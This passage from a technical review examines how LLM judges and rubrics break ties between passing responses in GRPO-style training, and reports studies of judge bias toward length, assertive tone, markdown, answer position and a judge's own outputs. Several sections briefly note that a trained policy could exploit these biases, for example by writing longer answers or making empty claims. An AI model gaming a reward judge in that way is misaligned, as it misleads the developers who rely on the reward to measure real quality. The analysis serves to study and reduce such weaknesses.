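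The dead zone can also erase a clear result. In the earlier group of four memos, A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D. Their fitted scores of 0.26, 0.26, 0.26 and −0.78 become z values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Only D is outside the dead zone, so its value is centered on itself and becomes zero. D gets no penalty, although it lost every comparison. In the ablation, adding the dead zone alone raised average accuracy from 32.0% to 32.6% but lowered the share fixed in three tries from 45.6% to 44.0%. Both measures improved only when the flattening curve was also added, to 33.2% and 46.6%.

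Applying the limit before standardizing would let a whole group stay tied. For instance, a lead of 0.4 in Bradley-Terry scores means a 60% chance of winning, and a developer could ignore any smaller lead. The right limit would depend on λ, the setting that pulls the fitted scores toward zero.

A developer can instead set a confidence threshold by repeating the comparison and breaking the tie only when the verdicts agree. Suppose the judge picks the better of two close responses two-thirds of the time, about as often as GPT-5 did on small gaps in Landesberg's study. If the developer requires three matching verdicts out of three, the chance that all are right is 8/27 and the chance that all are wrong is 1/27. The judge then settles a third of the pairs and is right about 89% of the time on those. If the responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, all three verdicts will still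 agree a quarter of the time. These figures assume independent errors, so they don't hold if the judge has a stable bias.

Neither threshold establishes how many ties there should be. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) based that number on expert judgments. Experts ranked research reports, with ties allowed, and a language model scored the same reports. The researchers treated two scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, which they chose to bring the model's share of ties as close as possible to the experts' share. This is a useful correction for judges that rarely declare ties, but it matches only the number of ties, so the model and the experts may still disagree about which pairs are tied.

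The threshold also has to come from pairs like those being graded. Hwang and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs overall, counting it as a disagreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. For the two systems furthest apart in quality, the experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs and with the model on 83.7%. For the two best systems, which were close in quality, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. A threshold based on a broad mix of responses could therefore break too many ties in an all-pass group. It would be better to base the threshold on expert comparisons of responses from the current policy that passed the rubric.

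*RLMR* drops a group from training if all its rewards are above a high threshold, all are below a low one, or every response breaks a constraint. When too few groups remain, it replaces the dropped ones with new prompts. Dropping groups raised the WritingBench score from 7.34 to 7.93 and the WriteEval win rate from 9.31% to 11.56%, while the IFEval score fell by half a point. Liao and colleagues tested the three conditions together, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from skipping groups in which every response was already good.

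Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so leaving some responses tied gives the remaining differences more weight. In a fully ranked group of eight with evenly spaced rewards, the best response has an advantage of 1.53. If the developer ties the middle six, that advantage rises to 2.00, even if the judge is no surer about the best and worst responses. A threshold meant to make training more cautious therefore works better without the division.

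## Whether comparison brings back the biases of preference labels

A judge that breaks ties by comparing responses can reward the surface features that developers adopted rubrics to avoid, such as length, a confident tone or flattery. The danger is greatest when every response passes. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry model explains why:

P(A preferred) = σ(β·Δquality + γ·Δsurface)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), Δquality is A's lead over B in quality, and Δsurface is A's lead on a surface feature. The constants β and γ set how strongly the judge responds to each. Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.5, and the worse answer is one unit ahead on the surface feature.

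| Quality gap | Better answer wins, unbiased judge | Better answer wins, biased judge | Bias as a share of the total pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | 71% |

The bias is 0.5 in every row, but it affects the verdict more as the answers get closer in quality. When the gap is below 0.5, the judge picks the worse answer more than half the time, and taking the majority of repeated comparisons makes that error more likely. The majority of eleven independent comparisons favors the better answer 99% of the time at a gap of 2, but only 31% of the time at a gap of 0.2.

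A judge giving absolute scores can have the same bias without it showing in the scores. If a confident tone adds a third of a point to the judge's impression, rounding to a whole number will often remove the difference. Rounding also removes small differences in quality, so a finding that absolute grading is less biased may only mean that it is less sensitive to differences of any kind.

### Answers that follow every instruction

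Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to an all-pass group in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They built 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed all three rules, then rewrote them to be more assertive, more prolix (longer and more complex) or more sycophantic without breaking any rule.

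Each judge compared an original answer with its rewritten version, in both orders, and could declare a tie. Under the prompt, the judge had to check the formatting rules one by one, use no other criterion, and ignore length. This amounts to a comparison anchored to a three-item rubric that both answers pass, so the correct verdict is always a tie.

| Judge | Ties from comparison | Ties from absolute scores |
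|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When comparing responses, the judges tended to favor the rewritten versions. An assertive tone swayed the larger judges most, while the smaller ones often preferred wordiness. All four models date from late 2024. Tripathi and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because they had a strong position bias and didn't expose the token probabilities the method needed.

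The high rate of ties under absolute scoring doesn't prove good judgment, since a judge that gave every answer a 6 would always tie. A second test addresses this by pairing an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three. When the tone was left unchanged, both methods usually identified the answer that followed the rules. When the rule-breaking answer was made assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules. Absolute scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

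Those results fit the model, because the tone mattered most where the gap was small. They also show that absolute scoring resisted the bias while still detecting real failures. But the criterion covered those failures, so the test doesn't show that absolute scoring can distinguish two answers that both pass, which is the reason for using comparison.

Tripathi and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had o3-mini rewrite the loser in one of the three styles without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of cases under absolute scoring. The rates were nearly the same for all three styles, and larger judges were no less likely to switch than smaller ones.

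This second result is weaker evidence of bias. On an open-ended question, a clearer or more courteous answer may be better, and the experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control. Coarse scores also make reversals rarer. The formatting test avoids the first problem, because tone has no bearing on whether an answer has three paragraphs.

### When the worse answer looks better

*The Comparative Trap*, an earlier paper by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), found that neither method is better everywhere. It tested judges on MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but doesn't. For the comparisons, judges had general advice to put the instruction first but no rubric for the question. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

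| Judge | Adversarial, separate scores | Adversarial, comparison | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Comparison did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. Its disadvantage on misleading pairs was 16 points for the weakest judge but only 2 for the strongest, so the problem may be even smaller for current models. On MT-Bench, part of comparison's advantage probably comes from ties between whole-number scores.

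The judges often noticed the fault and still chose the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict, and 64 of them correctly described the weakness of the answer that won. This suggests that the errors come from how the judge weighs what it notices when it sees both answers together. To address this, they have the judge analyze each answer alone, then give it both analyses when it compares the answers. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. On MT-Bench, the same step lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about three points.

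### Evidence from newer judges

No published study appears to have repeated the formatting test on judges from 2026. Two papers from that year come close to doing so, and they seem to disagree.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built pairs of answers with the same content, so a tie was again the correct verdict. The five judges dated from 2024 and 2025, and the baseline prompt contained no rubric. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other.

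| Judge | Preference for markdown over plain prose | Preference for a padded answer about 2.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown is the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. A score of +0.76 means that the markdown version won at least 88% of the pairs with a winner. In the model above, an unbiased judge would need a quality gap of two units to choose one response that often. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, so better readability probably doesn't explain most of the judges' preference.

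The second paper, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), reports that the bias toward length has almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The newest judges may well be less biased, but that figure can't establish it. Longer answers are often more complete, so even an unbiased judge should favor them to some extent. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of only 0.001, yet it strongly preferred padding in Soumik's test and changed 39% of its verdicts when Tripathi and colleagues made the losing answer wordier. A correlation across ordinary pairs doesn't hold quality constant, and it can evidently miss a bias that controlled pairs reveal.

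Position bias persists in some models. Norman and colleagues measured it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first response. That distance was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favored one position about 69% of the time. Soumik found almost no position bias, but tested it with identical answers, where a judge can easily see that a tie is right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on identical answers but still favored one position in 62.5% of the verdicts on MT-Bench.

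### Unstable winners and stable biases

When two answers are nearly equal, an arbitrary detail can decide the winner. Yagubyan had two judges pick winners between answers that both scored above 9 out of 10, and also tried a second prompt with the same meaning. The new wording changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. The two judges agreed on 76% of tasks.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the response labeled A won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan attributes to a preference for the first position. The description of the method leaves some doubt about this, because Yagubyan randomized the order across trials but also uses A as the name of a particular response. The judge may have preferred that response regardless of its position.

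Close calls also cause much of the instability in other judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on the same pairs, with random sampling turned off. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly where the answers were close.

Repeating a comparison can settle such cases, but it can't remove a stable bias. Yagubyan calculated that the majority verdict of 11 trials matches that of 50 about 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues found that the two judges with the most severe position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95. A judge's consistency therefore doesn't show that it is accurate.

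### Preference for a model's own answers

Self-preference bias is a judge model's tendency to favor its own answers, or those of related models, beyond their merit. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares the size of this bias under different grading methods. The paper's main test uses IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check.

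For comparison, the judge received both answers and the full list of criteria, and decided which answer satisfied the criteria better or called a tie. It saw each pair in both orders. For absolute grading, it received the same criteria but only one answer. The results are therefore direct evidence about rubric-anchored comparison, although all nine judges that made comparisons were open-weight models, and GPT-5 and Claude did only absolute grading.

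Among answers that should have lost, the measure divides the rate at which a judge wrongly favors its own by the rate at which it wrongly favors those from unrelated models. If those rates are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5. Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference in comparison than in rubric grading. They suggest that a judge can more easily recognize and favor its own answer when it is shown beside another model's.

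Self-preference persisted when the judge graded one answer at a time. In a test of programming answers, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failed check in its own program as in one from an unrelated model. The ratio fell when Pombal and colleagues controlled for how hard the answers were to grade, but it mostly stayed well above 1. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more, on a 100-point scale, than a panel's scores would justify, but the two Llama judges were harder on their own medical answers than on other models'.

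Self-preference should matter less when breaking ties within a GRPO group, because all the responses normally come from one policy and the judge isn't comparing its own response with another model's. It could still favor the response most like its own writing, and over many updates this might pull the policy toward the judge's style. The bias is a more immediate problem for benchmarks that compare different models, or for groups that include an answer from another model.

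### Biases in absolute grading

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the best case for absolute grading. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers against the official standards. Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's but scored almost the same on average, at 0.875 of full marks to Luna's 0.868. Neither model noticeably favored its own answers. Luna scored Claude's answers 0.012 higher than its own, and Claude scored its own answers 0.003 higher than Luna's.

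Lin also removed parts of the grading standard for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well reduced agreement among the judges from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means that all judges give the same scores. The official answer therefore contributed much more to agreement than the criteria did, so the result is limited evidence about rubrics for questions with no official answer, like the one from the New Hampshire lawyer.

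The experiment also included few contrasts between two good answers. The essays' scores differed by less than 0.04 between writers, and Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't separate them. Grading that barely separates good essays will show little bias among them, but it also won't break ties.

Absolute grading also has a position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) changed the order in which a rubric listed its five possible scores. If order didn't matter, each position would get 20% of the choices. When grading summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite tendency. Changing the order of the criteria also moved the average score on one criterion by as much as 0.80 points out of 5.

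These effects can change which response wins. Averaging scores over ten balanced orders, instead of using the standard order, changed which of four responses scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of those changes may come from ties, because an average can separate responses that have the same whole-number score.

Position bias is probably less dangerous in training than a bias toward longer responses. The grader's prompt sets the order of the options, so if the developer orders all responses the same way, a policy can't improve its score by changing its position, but it can easily learn to write more.

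### Human examiners

People who compare work side by side also respond to features that shouldn't count. Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, took 40 scripts from a British school exam in physical education and prepared a second version of each. Ten experienced examiners then ranked scripts in sets of four by overall performance, and no examiner saw both versions of the same script. They knew the mark scheme but didn't have to apply it point by point.

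| Change to the script | Scripts | Average effect, in marks out of 60 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong answers replaced with blanks | 10 | −5.2 | 0.026 |
| easier handwriting | 10 | +4.7 | 0.054 |
| better spelling, punctuation and grammar | 10 | +1.3 | 0.444 |
| neater appearance | 10 | +1.0 | 0.776 |

A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero marks, so the first change should have had no effect. Five marks is a large penalty, but the estimates are rough because there were only ten scripts per feature, and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running four tests. An earlier experiment by Bramley found a penalty of about two marks for blanks, which was also not significant. The effect of handwriting may be partly legitimate, since examiners can't reward answers they can't read.

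Chambers and Cunningham were most concerned that such biases are hidden. A marker who follows a mark scheme records a score for each question, which others can check later, but an overall ranking leaves no such record. Two of the examiners said handwriting might have influenced them, and one of them had tried to ignore it. The broader claim that people judge better by comparing than by scoring is also in dispute. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) argues that the research literature treats the claim's psychological basis superficially.

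### How little evidence covers comparison with a rubric

Most of the evidence for surface bias comes from comparisons made without criteria for the particular question. These include the MT-Bench experiments, the adversarial pairs, Soumik's baseline and Yagubyan's repeated trials. A judge with a good rubric might behave differently, as Sun and colleagues found on misleading pairs. But criteria help on those pairs by identifying what the attractive answer lacks, which they can't do when both answers meet every criterion.

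Only two of the studies here test for surface bias or self-preference with the criteria in the comparison prompt and a program checking the answers. The formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues matches the all-pass case well, but it used judges from 2024 and rules that an answer either obeys or doesn't, whereas one answer can meet a legal criterion better than another even when both pass. Pombal and colleagues used more judges and more varied instructions, but they measured only self-preference, and only in pairs where one answer should have lost.

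In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with displayed citations, stricter instructions removed the bias but also made judges overlook missing steps. A better test would take responses that have all passed an expert's rubric, vary their length or tone while keeping the substance fixed, and have current judges compare them with and without the rubric. It would also need pairs with a known difference in substance, to show whether a judge that ignores length can still identify the deeper legal argument.

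### What each remedy removes

Telling a judge to ignore a feature is the easiest remedy and seems to be the weakest. In the formatting test, judges still favored longer answers after an instruction not to consider length. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the score options, 99% of the bias remained. Giving worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third.

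**Judging in both orders** removes only position bias. For example, suppose that going first adds 0.4 to a response's side of the model and going second subtracts 0.4. The worse answer is again one unit ahead on the surface feature, and the developer accepts a winner only if it wins in both orders.

| Quality gap | Better answer wins one comparison in random order | Pairs left tied by the two-order rule | Better answer wins, among settled pairs |
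|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 31% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 51% | 35% |

The rule makes the accepted verdicts more reliable when the quality gap is large. When the gap is small, it removes many of the verdicts that depended on position, but the surface feature mostly determines those that remain. The extra ties still reduce wrong updates.

Soumik's tests on MT-Bench show a modest benefit on ordinary pairs. Reversing the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points. Adding a general five-part rubric and step-by-step reasoning brought the gain to 7.5 points, and the same combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points. These gains don't show that the judges stopped favoring markdown, because agreement can rise simply because the method produces more ties where people also saw one.

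**Length matching** makes the two responses equal or nearly equal in length, which removes the direct effect of length. Tone and formatting can still decide the verdict. Matching may also remove a real difference in quality, because a longer answer sometimes covers more. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* raised the same difficulty. Matching is safest when the developer can choose pairs that already have similar lengths, because asking a model to shorten or extend a response may change its substance.

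**Mixed-family panels** mainly address self-preference. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, but tested the panel only on rubric grading. For GPT-5's programs, the self-preference ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The judges also wrongly passed the same criteria more often than chance would predict, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes.

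A panel of judges would reduce some surface biases more than others. Soumik's five judges had length biases in both directions, with an average of +0.18, so combining them would cancel part of the bias. All five favored markdown, with an average bias of +0.53. Four of them favored it strongly, so a majority vote would probably favor markdown nearly every time.

**Verdicts on each criterion** narrow the question, and a developer can inspect them for suspicious patterns. A judge asked only about the use of the state supreme court's holding has less reason to consider a memo's headings or friendly closing line. If this makes γ smaller, the method reduces the bias. But a general liking for one memo could still influence every verdict. Suppose that on each of five equally weighted criteria, the better memo leads by 0.2 in quality and trails by one unit on the surface feature. It wins each criterion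 43% of the time and, if the verdicts are independent, a majority of the five only 36% of the time. Combining the biased verdicts makes the result less accurate than a single verdict, even though it looks more careful.

No study has directly tested how much γ falls when judges compare passing responses one criterion at a time. The most promising version of this comparison would limit what the judge can see. A model could first extract what each memo says about the holding, leaving out its formatting and position in the memo, and the judge could then compare the two extracts or declare a tie. Zhao and colleagues' procedure for removing citations worked in a similar way. Extraction could introduce its own errors, such as making a vague argument sound more precise, so a developer would need to check a sample of extracts against the original memos.

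## Using comparisons to write new criteria

A developer can have a model compare two strong responses, identify what makes one better, and add that difference to the rubric as a new criterion. The judge then grades each response separately against the longer rubric, so training returns to absolute grading instead of rewarding the verdict of the comparison.

Suppose four memos on the New Hampshire charge meet all five criteria, but one advises the client to delete the video. A model that compares this memo with another could write the criterion "tells the client to preserve the recording" and give it a weight of 8. Three memos now score 45/45 and the fourth scores 37/45, so GRPO lowers the probability of the fourth. The developer can read the new criterion before it affects training, and could delete it if the model had instead written "uses headings to separate the arguments".

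### Why mistakes about the best responses cost most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to concentrate on strong responses. They consider training that maximizes a reward while a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In the ideal result, the policy's original probability for each response is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If quality and reward are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the original policy's responses, the trained policy's average quality is

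∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here q(u) is the true quality of a response with reward u. The factor e^(u/β) makes high rewards count for much more than low ones. With β = 0.2, the trained policy draws about 40% of its responses from the tenth with the highest rewards and 0.4% from the tenth with the lowest. Reversing the order within the top tenth therefore lowers average quality 90 times as much as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

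With a correct reward, average quality approaches 1 as β shrinks. If the reward ranks the best tenth of responses in reverse order, average quality peaks at about 0.925 and then falls toward 0.90, because the policy increasingly favors the weakest responses in that tenth. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward that scores most responses wrongly can still produce a nearly ideal result if it ranks the top 10% correctly.

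The theorem assumes evenly spread rewards, which never tie, so it doesn't strictly apply to a rubric that many responses pass, but the formula for the ideal policy still does. If the best tenth of responses all get the same reward, the policy keeps them in their original proportions, and average quality approaches 0.95. A tie at the top is worse than a correct ranking but better than a reversed one, so breaking the tie with a bad new criterion can do more harm than leaving it.

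### Refining a rubric with strong responses

The method in *Chasing the Tail* starts with a pool of responses from models stronger than the policy:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the question alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A model scores the pool with this rubric, and a program picks the two highest-scoring responses.
3. GPT-4.1 reads both responses and revises the rubric to separate them. It can add, reword, split or delete criteria.
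4. The process repeats with the revised rubric.

In one example, a girl has pain near the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers diagnose a blood clot in the cavernous sinus, a vein behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer meets. The first answer now scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22. Two of the three points separating them are for imaging. The third is for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected, although the first answer, as printed, mentions only the sixth nerve. The paper may have shortened that answer, but a new criterion can also introduce grading errors.

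Zhang and colleagues tested pairs from a "good" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a "great" one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and diverse pairs from 16 leading models. They measured how often each rubric's preference between two responses matched GPT-4.1's on 1,000 prompts. The high-reward pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the low-reward pairs from its weaker base model. They also used the rubrics to train the base model. The last two columns show results for the policy trained on medical questions: its win rate against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its HealthBench score.

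| Rubric | Agreement, high-reward (%) | Agreement, low-reward (%) | Medical win rate (%) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the question alone | 40.3 | 66.2 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| revised with one good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| revised with one great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| revised with four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| revised with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 34.4 | 0.351 |

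A rubric with agreement below 50% can still be better than a coin toss, because ties count as wrong. The rubric's preference is the majority result of five gradings and can be a tie, while GPT-4.1 always has to choose. If a rubric rates 40% of the pairs as ties and is right on two-thirds of the rest, its agreement is 40%. If each tie counted as half right, it would score 60%.

This way of counting also makes the improvement hard to interpret. Four great pairs raised agreement by 8.9 points in the high-reward region and 2.7 in the low-reward region, which fits the aim of the method. But a meaningless criterion that broke ties at random would also raise agreement, because it would be right about half the time. Randomly settling 18% of the pairs would add about nine points. The paper doesn't report the share of ties, so the agreement figures alone can't show that the new criteria identified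 better responses.

The training results are stronger evidence, because random criteria would be unlikely to improve the policy. One weakness of the win rates is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results, so a policy could win by matching GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both to remove disagreements between writer and judge. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there rose from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubric or a single pair peaked early and then got worse, while the one trained with four diverse pairs kept its gains for much longer.

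### Drawing criteria from the policy's own responses

A rubric revised before training can't cover every habit the policy will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* therefore extracts criteria at every training step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, one pair at a time. It lists differences that the rubric misses and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight criteria remain after it removes duplicates, and the judge uses them alongside the human-written ones.

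The theoretical argument is a bound on the error in the training update. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, then

error ≤ G × (total weight of the omitted criteria)

where G measures how sharply the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. The argument doesn't cover a criterion that has no place in the true reward, which would add an error of its own.

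The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, trained separately on general and expert questions. The control in the second row extracts criteria from one response at a time. In the third row, the earlier version is the policy from the previous step.

| Criteria in training | General rubric score | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Expert rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
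| human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 39.2 |
| plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 40.9 |
| plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 41.5 |

Extra criteria raised scores by about two points on new questions graded with human-written criteria, but it made little difference whether the extra criteria came from pairs or single responses. Criteria from pairs did clearly better on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with checkable answers. After training on expert questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 38.1% with criteria from pairs, 33.6% with criteria from single responses and 36.2% with human-written criteria alone. On AlpacaEval, criteria from pairs led to a gain of 8.6 points over human-written criteria, but only 2.4 after correcting for length, so longer answers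 probably account for much of the gain.

### Splitting a criterion that every response meets

*RuACT* also adds criteria during training, but without comparing responses. When all eight responses meet a criterion, a model reads only the question and that criterion and proposes finer "child" criteria. The judge marks the responses on each child, and a program keeps up to three children that some responses meet and others fail. The parent keeps half of its weight, and the children share the other half. If the eight-point criterion on the state supreme court's holding had two children, a memo that met the parent and one child would get 4 + 2 = 6 points.

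Responses that all pass a criterion do seem to differ in ways that child criteria could capture. When a separate model scored how well the responses met such a criterion, it gave them unequal scores in 71% of cases, although some of those differences may be noise. But useful child criteria are hard to write. Of 93,523 candidates, 64.1% produced the same mark for every response, and the program kept only 21.1%.

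*RuACT* then tested the child criteria on 300 new groups of responses, using another model's quality judgments as the reference. In the last row, the child criteria no longer matched their parent criteria.

| Scoring | Pairs with different rewards (%) | Agreement with quality judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| parent criteria only | 65.92 | 57.74 |
| with matching children | 88.85 | 60.77 |
| with shuffled children | 90.44 | 53.62 |

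Here a tied reward counts as half right, so random tie-breaking would leave agreement unchanged on average. The three-point gain is therefore better evidence of real differences than the agreement figures in *Chasing the Tail*, though it is modest. If the children had changed only the pairs that were tied before, they would have ordered about 63% of those pairs correctly, close to GPT-5's accuracy on small gaps in Landesberg's study.

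The shuffled children separated the most pairs but agreed least with the quality judgments, even less than the parents alone, so they evidently reversed some correct rankings as well as breaking ties badly. A developer who chose criteria only by how many ties they broke would have picked the shuffled children.

Splitting criteria had a small effect on the trained policies. It raised Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks from 56.52 to 57.34, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 45.04 to 46.98.

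### Sorting the differences first

Two good responses may differ in many ways, most of them unimportant. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to identify which differences matter before it writes criteria. For each difference, the judge quotes both responses and labels the difference material or immaterial. Length, style and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them or the content is otherwise identical. The judge then writes criteria from the material differences, compares the responses on each one, and picks a winner.

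To create training examples, a larger model goes through the same stages. It writes the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the full responses, which makes it harder to invent criteria that justify a preference. The list does contain short quotations from both responses, so the separation is incomplete. A program discards examples in which the final verdict contradicts the preference label or a quotation doesn't match the text. The differences and criteria in the remaining examples become reference evidence for reinforcement learning, where the reward is

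R = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × (matched evidence / K)

The program checks only the judge's first K claims, where K is the number of reference items, so a superficial claim can use up one of the K places without earning credit. Each claim can match only one item. A correct verdict that fully matches three of four items scores 0.75, and a wrong verdict scores 0.

| Training of the 8B judge | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
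|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning on the examples | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| plus reward for correct verdicts only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| plus reward for verdicts and evidence | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Spurious correctness means a correct verdict without matching evidence. Rewarding verdicts alone nearly doubled its rate, so a judge can get better at predicting preferences while giving worse reasons. Rewarding matching evidence reduced the rate to 5.1%, which is less surprising because the training targeted it directly. RM-Bench is a fairer test because the worse answer in many of its pairs has a more polished style. On that benchmark, the evidence reward raised accuracy by 4.3 points over rewarding verdicts alone.

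*RIGHTDIFF* produces a verdict on one pair, not a permanent criterion. A developer could collect the material differences it identifies as candidate rubric criteria, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. Their reference evidence also depends on which differences a model classifies as material and on preference labels that may be biased.

### How a bias becomes a criterion

Suppose annotators prefer longer legal memos regardless of content. A model that explains their choices might write the criterion "discusses each argument in depth". This sounds reasonable, and longer memos will usually meet it. A judge that applies it to each memo separately will then reward length, even if it would have ignored length in a direct comparison.

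Checking criteria against the original preferences doesn't solve this problem. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a rubric only if a judge using it reproduces the preference label. If the label rewarded length, a rubric that rewards length will pass. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a length criterion can separate many pairs even when the longer response wins only about half of them. It drops such criteria by requiring the preferred response to score higher in a minimum share of pairs, which raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But if annotators favored the longer response in 65% of pairs, a length criterion would still pass a 60% threshold.

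Criteria derived from preferences can still reduce bias when the labels are good. In *CDRRM*, an untuned Qwen3-8B judge scored 86.1% on RM-Bench using criteria based on a detailed contrast of the two responses, compared with 74.7% for a trained judge without criteria. In one case, a user asked for an executive summary, and the longer of two answers broke off mid-sentence. The generated rubric correctly required a complete summary, but it also banned headings and bullet points that the user hadn't requested. The second rule would penalize a good summary with headings because the bad answer in this pair had them.

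In *Chasing the Tail* and *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the model that writes the criteria also decides what counts as better, because it isn't given human preferences or told which response is better. Its own preferences can therefore enter the rubric. Zhang and colleagues report that their criteria are substantive rather than stylistic, and many of their examples fit that description, such as a criterion on when to fit an artificial eye after surgery. But another criterion requires a clear separation between diagnosis, reasoning and disclaimers, and the most common type of revision, at 16.7%, required explicit statements, justifications or declarations. Such requirements can be legitimate, but they also encourage empty claims like those that fooled the judge in *OPD Before RL*.

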